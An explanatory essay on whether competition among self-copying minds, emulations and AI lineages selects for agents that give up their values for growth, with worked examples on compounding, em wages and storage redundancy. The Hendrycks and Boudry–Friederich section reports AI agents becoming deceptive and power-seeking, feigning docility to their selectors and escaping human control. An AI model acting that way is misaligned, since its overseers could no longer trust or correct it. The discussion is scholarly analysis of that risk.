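# Will long-run competition make future agents trade their values for speed and growth?

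## What does it mean for agents to trade their values for growth?

A few writers on the far future argue that competition could determine what that future contains, against the wishes of almost everyone who takes part. An agent that can copy itself or build successors can spend time and resources making sure that they share its values. An agent that skips this step grows slightly faster, and over enough time it becomes enormously larger. Most of the future would then belong to the descendants of agents that did not care what their descendants valued. Writers have developed this argument for two settings, crowded economies of digital minds and races to settle space.

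Suppose two software minds earn wages and spend them on computers to run more copies of themselves. They start with the same skills and savings, and both love music. The founder of lineage A wants its successors to love music too, so A checks every new copy and upgraded version before it starts work, and discards those that have lost interest. The founder of lineage B doesn't mind what its successors love, so B puts each copy to work at once. If the checks slow A's growth by 1%, B outgrows A, even though B is no cleverer or more ruthless.

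An agent's final values are the things it wants for their own sake, rather than as a means to something else. In this case, music is a final value and computers are a means. A lineage is an agent together with its copies, descendants and designed successors. Lineage A is value-preserving because it spends resources or time to keep its successors' final values the same. Lineage B is value-indifferent and spends nothing on this. Verification cost is the resources and time A uses to confirm that a copy or successor has the intended values. Value drift is a change in the final values of an agent or its descendants that the original agent would not have chosen, so changes it would have welcomed do not count.

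In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes B's advantage: value systems that care less about drift need not spend resources preventing it. He lists this among other possible advantages and does not estimate its size. The talk gives more attention to locust-like values, which an agent satisfies by growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, with no further use for them. B need not start with such values, but it poses a similar problem for strategy stealing, the hope that an agent can copy a rival's way of gaining resources while keeping its own final values to act on later. Part of B's method is not guarding its values, and A cannot copy that part without giving up the protection of its own.

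The idea goes back at least to the economist Robin Hanson. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that cheap copying of human minds in software could make Darwinian evolution of values a powerful force again, and in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied selection to waves of interstellar settlers. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) warned that unrestrained competition among emulations (software models of particular human brains that can do those people's work and are easy to copy) could remove happiness, humour and conscious experience from the future. Carl Shulman gave an Oxford seminar in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how competition could force minds to accept alterations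 that put their values at risk. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) named the general danger "value erosion" and noted that Bostrom, Hanson and Paul Christiano, who had written of "greedy patterns", had already described it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi (2023) supplied a definition and a historical precedent. Carlsmith (2025) distinguished races that every side would rather call off from contests in which some values are at an inherent disadvantage.

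### Selection, drift and deliberate trade

These papers often describe three processes together. Each can lead to a future full of agents with values that nobody held at the start, but they require different conditions.

Selection can spread some values even if no agent ever changes its values and every copy is perfect, because agents with those values leave more copies. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson describes how settlers become outnumbered if they travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate. Selection needs a variety of values, a link between an agent's values and its growth, successors that inherit those values, and time. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* lists the conditions for settlers in space: enough diversity or mutability in what colonists want, enough autonomy for colonies to act on it, and enough distance between the starting points of rival waves for selection to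 take hold at the leading edge, the outermost settled region. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes that settlement in short hops passes through many generations, while long-range settlement passes through few. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

Faithful copying protects a lineage's values, but not their share of the whole population. If a third lineage loved growth itself, and preserved that value as carefully as A preserves its love of music, it could overtake A while doing just as much verification. Selection also depends on fairly faithful copying, because an advantage can't build up unless successors inherit it.

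Drift, by contrast, can happen within a single lineage that has no rivals. It occurs when copying is imperfect, copies diverge through experience, or designers alter their successors, and nobody checks or corrects the result. Two emulations that begin as the same person may want different things after a year in different jobs. Shulman describes a remedy, which is to save a mind whose loyalties its makers have tested, let each copy work for a limited time, then delete that copy and start a fresh one from the saved state. This works only if the copies consent to deletion or somebody can impose it on them.

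Drift alone has no particular direction. B's descendants might come to love chess or sleep, and a lineage that loved sleep would lose its lead. Drift favours growth only when selection acts on the variety it produces. In Carlsmith's example of drift and selection working together, agents that first wanted money or power as a means start to want it for its own sake, and this may give them an edge over agents that still have other uses for it.

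Of the three, only a deliberate trade fits the ordinary meaning of "trading values for growth". The agent accepts a change knowing that it will make the agent or its successors more productive but may also alter what they want. Shulman's example is an alteration to emulation software that raises output but also the risk of insanity or changed values. The example is set in Malthusian competition, where population grows until income only just covers the cost of existing. A modest gain in productivity then lets a group expand enormously, and falling behind can push it below subsistence. Shulman argues that risky alterations could spread widely under this pressure.

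Growth that produces successors who don't care about music looks worthless to a founder who loves it, because those successors won't serve the founder's values. The trade still makes sense if refusing it is worse. By the founder's values, a successor with a nine-in-ten chance of still loving music is better than no successor. The trade can also make sense to an agent that simply wants descendants, whatever they are like. A deliberate trade therefore requires an agent with some foresight, an alteration that really does sacrifice fidelity to the agent's values for growth, and either a threat or a weak attachment to those values. If the threat comes from rivals in the same position, the trade also requires that they fail to agree on restraint.

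One contest can involve both selection and deliberate trade. Dafoe's interview with 80,000 Hours describes how pressure from a fitter group eventually forces other groups to adopt its ways or lose their resources to it. Groups that adopt its ways have made a trade, while groups that lose their resources are selected against. The distinction matters for remedies. Checking copies stops drift but not selection among lineages. An agreement among rivals could end trades that they all regret, but a lineage with locust-like values would have no reason to sign.

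### How a small cost compounds

The arithmetic behind the argument fits in two lines. Suppose that preserving values lowers a lineage's growth rate by a fraction c. By the time the faster lineage has doubled N times, and so multiplied its size by 2^N, the slower one has multiplied its own by only 2^((1−c)N). From an equal start, the faster lineage is then ahead by a factor of

2^(cN).

With c at 1%, the factor is 2 after 100 doublings, when B holds two-thirds of the total, and 1,024 after 1,000 doublings, when B holds 99.9%. The factor depends only on the product of c and N, so a 10% handicap has the same effect in 100 doublings as a 1% handicap has in 1,000. Even if A begins a million times larger than B, a 1% handicap erases A's lead after about 2,000 doublings.

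The formula compares only the sizes of A and B, and A grows too, doubling 990 times while B doubles 1,000 times. B's lead hurts A only if both draw on the same limited stock of something, such as computers, customers or stars. Such limits also cap N, since 1,000 doublings would multiply a population by about 10^301, far beyond any physical supply. In a full economy, the faster lineage can still gain ground by filling more of the vacancies left when old minds shut down, but the formula no longer gives the rate at which this happens.

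The compounding argument also depends on c being a constant reduction in A's growth rate, not a single delay. If A spends one doubling time perfecting its tests and then grows as fast as B, it stays behind B by a factor of 2, and its share of the total stays at a third.

It is also not certain that c is positive. Indifference to successors' values might itself slow growth, because successors with different values may cheat or fight one another, or lose interest in growing. Shulman's superorganisms, groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, get much of their strength from having the same stable values, which let them work together without contracts or courts. If that benefit outweighed the growth lost to checking successors' values, the value-preserving lineage would grow faster.

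Finally, the formula leaves out any interaction between the two lineages, such as trade, theft, fighting or lawmaking. A singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could forbid B's shortcut. Under defence dominance, where resources are much easier to hold than to take, A could keep what it has however large B became.

### The spread of farming

Assadi's example of competition imposing a change on this scale is the move from hunting and gathering to agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land, so it could support larger populations. As populations grew, farmers and hunter-gatherers came into conflict over land, and the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they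 displaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called the transition "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since nobody chose it. Stone Age people had no way to decide together across whole continents.

Assadi calls this kind of outcome an evolutionary future, meaning one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition excludes competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as a market or an election, and compromises that the dominant actors could have reached by bargaining. An evolutionary future can come about through changes in what actors prefer, changes in which kinds of actor dominate, or large side effects on others. Changed preferences are the hardest to undo, because even if competition later stops and somebody gets to choose, competition will already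 have shaped the chooser's values.

The definition also allows for an unchosen future that turns out well, whereas "value erosion" implies a bad outcome. Dafoe starts from the idea that intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice any human value that hinders performance. In the long run, this could spread forms of life, whether countries, companies or autonomous AIs, that lock in bad values. For Assadi, an evolutionary future would count as value erosion in the full sense if it fell drastically short of what would have been possible.

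Farming is a precedent for part of the argument, because replacement and forced adoption together spread it over a very long time even though it worsened the health of the people living through the change. Assadi claims only that this competitive account is "at least a plausible interpretation" of the evidence. The case is little evidence about verification costs, though. Foragers lost because farming fed more people per acre, not because they spent effort on keeping their children's values fixed. The most visible change was also in how people lived rather than in what they wanted for its own sake.

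In more recent history, technology and competition have gone along with longer, richer and freer lives, which is an obvious objection. Dafoe (2022), in a handbook chapter on AI governance, answers that earlier technological revolutions, including the Neolithic one, did not clearly improve people's circumstances. Gains since the industrial revolution may have come about because machines made human labour more productive and modern economies came to need educated, free workers. Dafoe adds that AI could reverse the trend if it replaces more labour than it assists.

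Assadi concedes that many modern practices survive even though they look like competitive handicaps. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Some constitutions and religious traditions have shaped events for centuries without any evident advantage. But Assadi gives two reasons to think competition could become stronger than it is now. First, income per person is far above subsistence, so people have a surplus to spend on whatever they care about. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then erode the surplus. Second, technology changes so quickly that a practice that wins at one level of technology has little time to spread before the next level arrives. If technology stabilized, the most competitive practices could spread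 until they displaced the rest.

Both reasons apply only if growth or invention runs out while competition continues, and neither shows that this will happen. A few centuries hold only about a dozen human generations, as Hanson noted in 1994, which suggests another reason why recent history is a weak test. If population doubled in every generation, a lineage with a 1% higher growth rate would finish about 9% ahead, which a historian could easily miss. Uploaded minds could reproduce faster than humans, because a copy needs no childhood or schooling before it starts work. The main limits on their reproduction, and therefore on the evolution of their values, would be economic and political.

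## Why would a crowded economy of digital minds favour those that accept changed values?

Once someone has made an emulation of a good lawyer, the supply of good lawyers depends mainly on the supply of computers. People would keep making copies as long as each earned more than its computer cost, so wages would fall to about that cost and leave workers with almost nothing to spare. A lineage of copies that refused an alteration that would make it more productive, for fear of changing what its members want, might then earn too little to pay for the computers it runs on. The fall in wages follows from ordinary economics if copying is cheap and unrestricted, but the claim about values needs several more assumptions.

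### How copying lowers wages

In 1994 Hanson imagined an upload, his term then for an em, who practises contract law and has no particular wish for more people like herself. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any initial savings, would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are far enough above that minimum, she agrees even if the copy has to borrow to buy its own computer.

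Each new copy of an uploaded lawyer competes for the same legal work and lowers the wage slightly. An upload who is willing to copy herself keeps doing so until the wage falls to the lowest she will accept. Most uploads might refuse, but a few willing ones are enough, provided there are too many of them to collude to keep wages high. The wage for contract law soon drops close to the lowest that any one capable lawyer will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers then lose their jobs, even though the total number of lawyers has grown, and a large share of those still working are copies of one woman. The same happens in trades where no upload has experience, because a copy can borrow money to train.

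Hanson later gave Gizmodo a formula for the point at which the wage stops falling. For each type of job,

w = h + T/n + p,

where w is the wage, h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and p is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete. Training matters less as copies multiply. If it costs a million credits and 10,000 copies share it, each must earn back 100 credits, but with 10 million copies each owes a tenth of a credit. Shulman adds that the cost of hardware moves too. Demand for copies bids up the price of computing while wages fall, until the two meet.

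Human wages might rise before they fall. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a simple growth model in which machines at first do only the few jobs where they have the strongest advantage, and human wages rise as machines become more productive. Once machines do most jobs, their replacement of human workers can outweigh this effect and lower wages. Rising wages during a period of improving machines are therefore weak evidence that wages will stay high.

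*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) estimates that once ems made from 1,000 humans compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities. Most humans before industry and almost all animals also lived this close to subsistence. For an em, subsistence means only covering the cost of running its mind, so an em on such a wage need not feel hunger, exhaustion or pain.

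### Two lineages on a thin margin

Suppose the two music-loving lineages, A and B, live in this economy. Renting a computer costs 100 credits a day for each worker. A worker produces 102 units of work a day, which sell for 1 credit each, so every worker makes a profit of 2 credits a day. Lineage B then adopts an alteration that raises each worker's output by 5%, to 107.1 units, while lineage A declines it.

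At the old price, B's workers clear 7.1 credits a day, about three and a half times as much as A's. If both lineages pay for new copies out of this surplus, B also grows about three and a half times as fast. A 5% difference in output thus makes A's growth 72% slower than B's, because rent takes nearly all of what either worker earns. Verification could also slow A's growth, since a daily check that cost only 1 credit per worker would halve its surplus.

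B's new copies add to the supply of work, and the price of work falls.

| Price of one unit of work | A's worker, after rent | B's worker, after rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 credits | +2.0 | +7.1 |
| 0.980 credits | 0 | +5.0 |
| 0.934 credits | −4.8 | 0 |

B has a reason to keep copying until the price falls to 0.934 credits, but A's workers start to lose money at 0.980. Without savings or help, A's workers cannot pay the rent, and B's copies take over their computers. This happens without anyone attacking them or breaking a contract. In Shulman's account, this is how a group that falls behind sinks below subsistence.

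The outcome depends heavily on how far ems' income exceeds their rent. If ems refused to copy themselves for less than three times the rent, B's 5% edge would cut the income of A's workers from 300 credits to about 286, and they would survive but live slightly less well. Hanson's factor of four leaves room for such a margin. In his 1994 essay he calls this kind of refusal a "values limit" on population growth and doubts that it would hold, because any capable em willing to work for less would multiply until it set the wage.

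### From thin margins to changed values

B's alteration might only have improved its memory. Shulman extends the argument to values by adding a way to discover alterations and a reason to accept dangerous ones. Experimenters could put thousands or millions of copies of one em through different kinds of education, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could also change the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the em impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. If some of those few also put values at risk, he thinks competition could still force everyone to adopt them.

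In the example, suppose B's alteration has a one-in-ten chance of changing a copy's final values. Accepting it makes A solvent again. But once everybody has the alteration, the wage settles at the new break-even point and all the workers are as poor as before. They then face the same choice about the next alteration. If each alteration carries the same independent risk and nobody screens out the failures, the chance that a line of copies still has its founder's values is 35% after ten alterations and below 10% after 22. Testing the altered copies and discarding those whose values had changed would slow this loss, but the money for the tests would have to come from a very small surplus.

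A founder who accepts an alteration to stay solvent is making a deliberate trade, which is what makes Shulman's argument distinctive. Selection shrinks the group that refuses, because it favours high output and a willingness to risk one's values, whatever those values are. Any resulting change in the altered copies' values is accidental drift, since the founder chose the alteration for its effect on output.

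Hanson's 1994 essay relies more on selection. As wages fall, the most common values soon become those of the few original uploads who will accept the least pay for each unit of output. After that, values can change only as fast as age or extreme circumstances change them. Lenders would speed up the process by seeking capable people with the most extreme and flexible values, who would be the most likely to repay. Hanson also considers cruder methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, which experimenters could try repeatedly on copies from the same starting point. He doesn't recommend these methods, but thinks somebody would use them if they worked. He suspects that ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough to make them unnecessary. If he is right, employers could often get the worker they want by choosing a different person, and there would be less pressure to take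 the risks Shulman describes.

The winners in Hanson's account are more restrained than the word "growth" suggests. He expects selection over many generations to favour values that earn a lineage the greatest long-term financial return, which differ from locust-like values. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves lose their share of wealth and population, as do those who copy wildly because they like having many copies, though the latter become numerous for a while first. The survivors spend nothing on "frills" that fail to pay for themselves in productivity. They also see little harm in making a copy that will probably run out of money and lose its computer, much as some people wouldn't mind forgetting a party.

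### Which people would end up with the jobs

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. That is about one original for every eight million people alive today. He compares this elite to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a thousand originals would supply all the variety in values and productivity that the economy needs, and each clan could contain billions or even trillions of copies.

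Hanson expects ems to be smart, gritty, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and more often married and religious than people today. They work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. Because they are poor, their attitudes move towards those of farming societies. They care more about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about sharing, consensus, travel, leisure and variety, though their attitudes to sex stay closer to those of foragers.

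Nearly all of this is selection among kinds of people who already exist, together with ordinary adaptation to hard circumstances. An em starts with the mental habits of the human it came from, and in Hanson's scenario people understand brains only well enough to make a limited set of useful changes. He thinks ems are unlikely to lose any major human capacity entirely, and more likely to have weaker inclinations towards things like art, sex or parenting. Caring less about art would count as value drift if the original person valued art for its own sake and would have objected to the change. The shift towards farmers' attitudes is harder to classify, because poverty can make people more dutiful without changing what they ultimately want. On the whole, Hanson predicts that values will change a lot across the population but only a little within each lineage.

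It also leaves little time for larger changes. Hanson roughly estimates from past trends that the em era would last a year or two of human time, with an economy that doubles in less than a month. The 1994 essay likewise ends the upload era once people can modify minds substantially or build human-level AI at a competitive cost, and Hanson finds it particularly hard to predict what happens after that. The alterations in Shulman's argument may mostly come in that later period.

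The economist Bryan Caplan argued at Econlib (2016) that Hanson's premises lead to a stranger conclusion than the one Hanson draws. If employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans, Caplan asked, why wouldn't they choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint? The answer depends on how much friendship, marriage and ambition help people work well, and Hanson's list of traits implies that they help a good deal. Either way, selection could move the population far from typical human values before anyone altered a mind.

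### Minds that work without experience

Shulman warns that risky changes could in time produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless, and cites Bostrom on the loss of conscious experience. Assadi describes an evolutionary process in which digital minds might first get better at their jobs, through greater focus, more commitment, more joy in the work or more fear of underperforming. Later they might lose whatever no longer helped them compete, as the ancestors of whales lost their feet. In the most extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds lose the ability to have conscious experiences because it doesn't help them compete economically.

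Competition could remove conscious experience only if experience is separable from the skills that employers pay for. Experience must also use resources, such as computing time, or a mind without it would have no advantage. And somebody must find an alteration that removes it, whether or not anyone intends that effect. If experience is part of how a brain plans or learns, removing it would lower output, so competition would preserve it. Assadi presents this loss of experience as hypothetical, and Hanson's view that ems would keep all their major capacities counts against it while brains remain too complex to redesign.

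Losing the capacity for experience would differ from value drift. A mind might keep producing and promoting music, and pass every test of its behaviour, after it had stopped experiencing anything when music played. That would be a loss to a founder who wanted its successors to enjoy music, but not to one who only wanted music to exist. An employer who measured only output would not notice the change.

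### What the squeeze depends on

Free copying is the most obvious requirement. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, writes that a Malthusian situation could quickly arise among uploads "unless reproduction were limited". A family of copies might limit its numbers to keep its price up and recover the cost of its training, but only until an equally skilled outsider decides to copy freely. Governments could do more. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could hold back copying, though it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. He also thinks a ban in only some countries would just delay the transition. Shulman points to the speed of growth. If two countries started with equal economies, and one doubled every three weeks while its stricter neighbour's doubled every six, the faster one would be about 400 times as large after a year.

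Hanson would prefer governments to tax uploads and their copies rather than forbid them, and to give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. A tax on each copy would not by itself widen the gap between wages and the cost of existing, because wages would settle at the new, higher cost. But the recipients would have an income that did not depend on their wages.

That kind of income changes the argument considerably. At the end of the example, each of A's workers falls short by 4.8 credits a day. If investments grew as fast as an economy that doubles every three weeks, they would return about 3.4% a day, and savings of about 142 credits per worker, less than a day and a half's rent, would cover the shortfall. A would survive with its values intact, but it would spend its whole return while others reinvested theirs, so its share of the economy's capital would halve every three weeks.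 With a hundred times as much capital per worker, A would spend only 1% of its return on the shortfall. Instead of eviction, it would face a 1% handicap that compounds slowly. A lineage that owned its computers would be in a similar position. It could run its own workers for about 95 credits' worth of output a day or rent the machines to B for 100, so keeping its values would cost it 5 credits a day.

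Hanson expects this split between survival and share. In remarks quoted in *Racing Toward the Spike*, he sees "very little chance" that the typical copy would escape near-subsistence income, but adds that somebody who limited their copying might turn a nest egg into great wealth for a few descendants. The 1994 essay describes such people as leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". *The Age of Em* applies the same reasoning to ordinary humans, who can no longer earn wages and whose share of wealth falls while their total wealth rises fast. This requires that owners can keep their property safe. If they can, copies that accept near-subsistence wages do most of the work, while only those who own property have anything left to spend on what they value.

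Shulman's argument also assumes that changes that make minds more productive will change their values. Many would not. For example, a music lover whose focus improved would still love music. One of the largest gains Shulman describes comes from saving a mind at its daily peak and running short-lived copies of it, which might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. This requires workers who accept deletion, and some people may already hold views that would let them. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt as an exact copy elsewhere. The argument applies only where a change that raises productivity also risks changing values, and nobody can easily get the gain without the risk.

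Even perfectly faithful copies could have expensive tastes, though. A worker with 2 credits to spare can buy music or save for another copy, and those who save will have more descendants. This competition would select against values that cost money to act on, even if no individual's values changed. A taste that cost little, or that helped a worker rest, could survive. Hanson's ems spend their leisure in beautiful and comfortable virtual worlds despite their low wages.

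### The objection from falling birth rates

Human populations have not behaved as Malthus expected. Writing in 2009, Bostrom notes that fertility has fallen dramatically in high-income countries. He adds that the world's population was growing by just over 1% a year, while its economy had grown by an average of about 3% a year over three decades. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that falling infant mortality and birth rates have weakened natural selection among humans. If rich people have few children, perhaps prosperous ems would make few copies of themselves, and wages would never fall to subsistence.

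Bostrom replies that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium. Their instincts about reproduction evolved under other conditions, and natural selection needs many generations to reshape them. If present conditions lasted long enough, he expects people would evolve an aversion to contraceptives, a strong desire for big families and perhaps a reluctance to spend years in education. Culture could produce the same result sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, have averaged nine children per woman and have grown even though many members leave. Bostrom concludes that "Malthus would eventually be vindicated" in a world frozen in its present state.

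Selection would take much less time among ems than among humans. Suppose that one human in a million belongs to a group with nine children per family, that all the children survive and stay in the group, and that everyone else only replaces themselves. The group would need a little over nine generations, or more than two centuries, to match the rest of the population. If one em in a million belonged to a group that doubled every three weeks, while the number of other ems stayed constant, that group would need 20 doublings, or about 14 months. Copying also preserves values more faithfully than upbringing does, so few of the new ems would abandon the outlook that made them numerous.

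Low average fertility would therefore not protect the em economy unless almost every capable em had low fertility or somebody enforced it. However, this reply shows only that selection would lead ems that are keen to copy themselves to dominate, not that any em would change its values along the way.

### Artificial agents in general

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, extended the evolutionary argument to AI agents of all kinds. As Boudry and Friederich set it out, he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variety, inheritance and unequal reproduction. AI development meets all three, since many different systems exist, developers build new ones from old ones, and some spread further than others. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives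 or partners who can return favours. Hendrycks thinks those circumstances are unlikely to hold for AI systems that far surpass humans. Competition would also push companies and governments to hand over decisions to the most effective agents, which he expects to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". He sees an early sign of this in the field's move from programs that people could inspect to neural networks that they can't.

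This version of the argument doesn't assume a subsistence wage or that agents start with human values. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, but breeders chose many of them for meekness and obedience, and an aggressive dog often leaves no offspring. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. They therefore judge whether a population is domesticated or wild by who controls its reproduction. In their example, people decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by copying itself with small variations and competing in the wild. Developers also borrow ideas from one another's systems and redesign them in large leaps, which makes the process even less like evolution in nature.

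They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed machines for lethality just as people have bred fighting dogs. They also accept that market competition can produce results nobody intended, and that some systems have already behaved deceptively without their programmers asking for it. Their main evidence about market competition comes from aviation and nuclear power, which became safer under competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. The comparison is weaker for a mind's values, because passengers hear about crashes, whereas a buyer of AI sees only how a system behaves.

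A system that understood how its makers were selecting it could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a motive to do this is already selfish, so the pretence can't explain the origin of its selfishness. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and correcting it. This answers Hendrycks's claim about origins, but Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a deceptive system would be no less dangerous if it acquired its motives in some other way.

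Friederich and Boudry agree with Hendrycks that selection could make superintelligent systems selfish and eager for dominance, but only if the systems escaped human control and copied themselves in competition for computing time and money. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, restates the case and adds that even hostile governments would want weapons that obey them. He also writes that the collaboration left Friederich less worried that evolution would produce selfish AI, though still worried about other catastrophes, and led Boudry himself to take the evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

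Hanson's ems would count as wild in this division, because his contract lawyer decides for herself whether to make a copy. But selection among them would not be blind, because she and her lenders can plan ahead. Hanson expects the lenders' foresight to make values change faster, because they would choose whoever was most likely to repay. Intelligent selectors protect values only if they select for them, and only if they can keep doing so against rivals who select for profit. Domestication does not preserve an animal's values either. Boudry suggests that AI developers should perhaps aim for the submissiveness of a cow in a Douglas Adams novel, whose deepest desire is for diners to eat it. An em lineage bred to love its work could be just as harmless and obliging while caring about nothing its founder cared about.

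## What does it cost to keep the values of copies and successors fixed?

The 1% handicap that lets lineage B outgrow lineage A combines the resources A uses for several jobs. If A wants its descendants to keep loving music, it needs a record of that love, an accurate way to copy the record, some protection against work changing each copy's values, and a test for any successor with a new design. The resources these jobs require differ enormously. B would do some of them too, for its own reasons, so those jobs give B no advantage.

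| What A must do | How often A pays | Main cost | Scenario that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store a description of its values | Once, plus upkeep | A little storage | Probes that carry fixed instructions |
| Copy the description without error | With every copy | A little more storage | Long chains of settlers, each a copy of the last |
| Stop copies from changing with experience | Throughout each copy's life | Lost experience, and time spent briefing fresh copies | Ems that start out identical and take different jobs |
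| Check a redesigned successor | With every redesign | Delay, and the price of the tests | Ems with risky alterations, or AI systems that developers build from earlier ones |

Writers on these scenarios seldom say which cost they mean. A scenario about probes with fixed instructions works only if storing or copying the instructions takes significant resources, for instance because they add to a probe's mass. Shulman's scenario of risky alterations works only if testing a new design is slow, resource-intensive or unreliable. The opening example, in which A checks both new copies and upgraded versions, combines the last two rows of the table.

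How often A loses ground matters as much as how much it loses each time. A single delay leaves A behind by a fixed factor, while a loss in every generation lowers its growth rate, so the gap compounds. Redesigns fall somewhere between the two. A can keep running its old design while it tests a new one, so it loses only the improvement. Suppose the new design grows 5% faster and the test lasts for two of A's doubling times. B, which adopts the design at once, gains a tenth of a doubling. After 50 such rounds, B is ahead by five doublings, a factor of 32. If technology then matures and leaves nothing worth redesigning, the gap stops widening. But in an em economy with very thin margins, A might not survive the delays from testing.

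As a lineage grows, the resources spent on a test, like those spent on training an em, are shared among more exact copies of the approved design, so they matter less. The delay doesn't shrink in this way, because every copy waits for the same test. The main burdens on a large lineage are therefore delay and any check that it must repeat on each worker.

### Storing and copying values

A founder could write down its values, but Assadi notes that writing always loses some information, and later readers would have to apply the text to situations the founder never imagined. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) suggest storing a whole mind instead. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. With it, a lineage could wake a saved emulation of its founder, or an AI with the founder's outlook, and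 ask its opinion on a new case.

A computer holds such a mind as bits, each of them a 0 or a 1, and bits occasionally flip by accident. The remedy is to keep spare copies and take a vote. Suppose a machine stores a 1 three times, as 1 1 1, and a stray particle changes the middle copy, leaving 1 0 1. Once a day the machine compares the three, finds that the majority is 1, and rewrites all of them as 1. The error becomes permanent only if two of the three copies flip on the same day. If each copy flips with probability p per day, the chance of that is about

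3p².

If p, the chance that a copy flips on a given day, is one in a thousand, a single copy lasts about three years on average before it flips, and a group of three lasts about 900 years. A group of five fails only if at least three copies flip on the same day. The probability of that is about 10p³, so the group lasts more than a quarter of a million years on average.

Replying to a reader of the online summary of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden estimated how much redundancy it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. The estimate uses a published error rate for computer memory of about 1.5 flips a day in every 100 billion bits. At that rate, a bit with no spare copies would have a 0.4% chance of lasting the whole time. With three copies of each bit, the petabyte would still have about a million errors, but with five copies it would have a 99.99% chance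 of having none. Backups in different places would protect against earthquakes and careless deletion. If each of five sites had a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and somebody replaced the loss within a day, the chance that at least one site always had the data would be 99.96%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites would take 25 times the original storage.

The calculation treats failures as independent, but a fault in the voting program could corrupt every copy at once, and an enemy could try to destroy them all. The scheme also needs a civilization that keeps supplying electricity and new hardware, although losing those would be a more serious problem for a lineage than drift.

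The same reader wondered whether a civilization that gave 24/25 of its storage to redundancy would lose out to rivals. Finnveden agreed that the burden would be heavy if it applied to every bit the civilization used, but thought it would be small for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. If those files made up a millionth of A's data, keeping 25 copies of them would add 0.0024% to its storage. Finnveden also compared random errors to cancer, which seldom helps the animal that has it. Errors might split a lineage into squabbling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer, so B might want as much protection against them as A does, in which case that protection would add nothing to the handicap c.

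### Why a vote cannot protect a mind that learns

Error correction works when data is supposed to stay the same, but many of the bits in a working mind are supposed to change. Suppose A makes five copies of its founder and sends them to five different jobs. After a year, each copy has new memories, skills and habits, and their records differ in a vast number of places. A vote on each bit would produce a jumble. Restoring the original would erase what the copies had learned along with any change in their values, because error correction can't distinguish new knowledge from new desires.

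The problem would disappear if a mind kept its values in a separate file that learning didn't change. Finnveden and colleagues think some AI systems might work this way, and storing redundant copies of the file would then be nearly enough to protect the values. But they point out that humans, their only example of general intelligence, seem to hold their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. An em would inherit this mixture from the brain it copies.

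Votes can still help if they are about decisions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest putting a question to many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds and following the majority. If each of five advisers independently has a one-in-ten chance of having drifted, the chance that three or more have drifted is a little under 1%. But this works only against random drift. If all five have come to want money for its own sake after years of handling it, they will agree with one another, and the majority decision will reflect their changed values.

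### Resets and superorganisms

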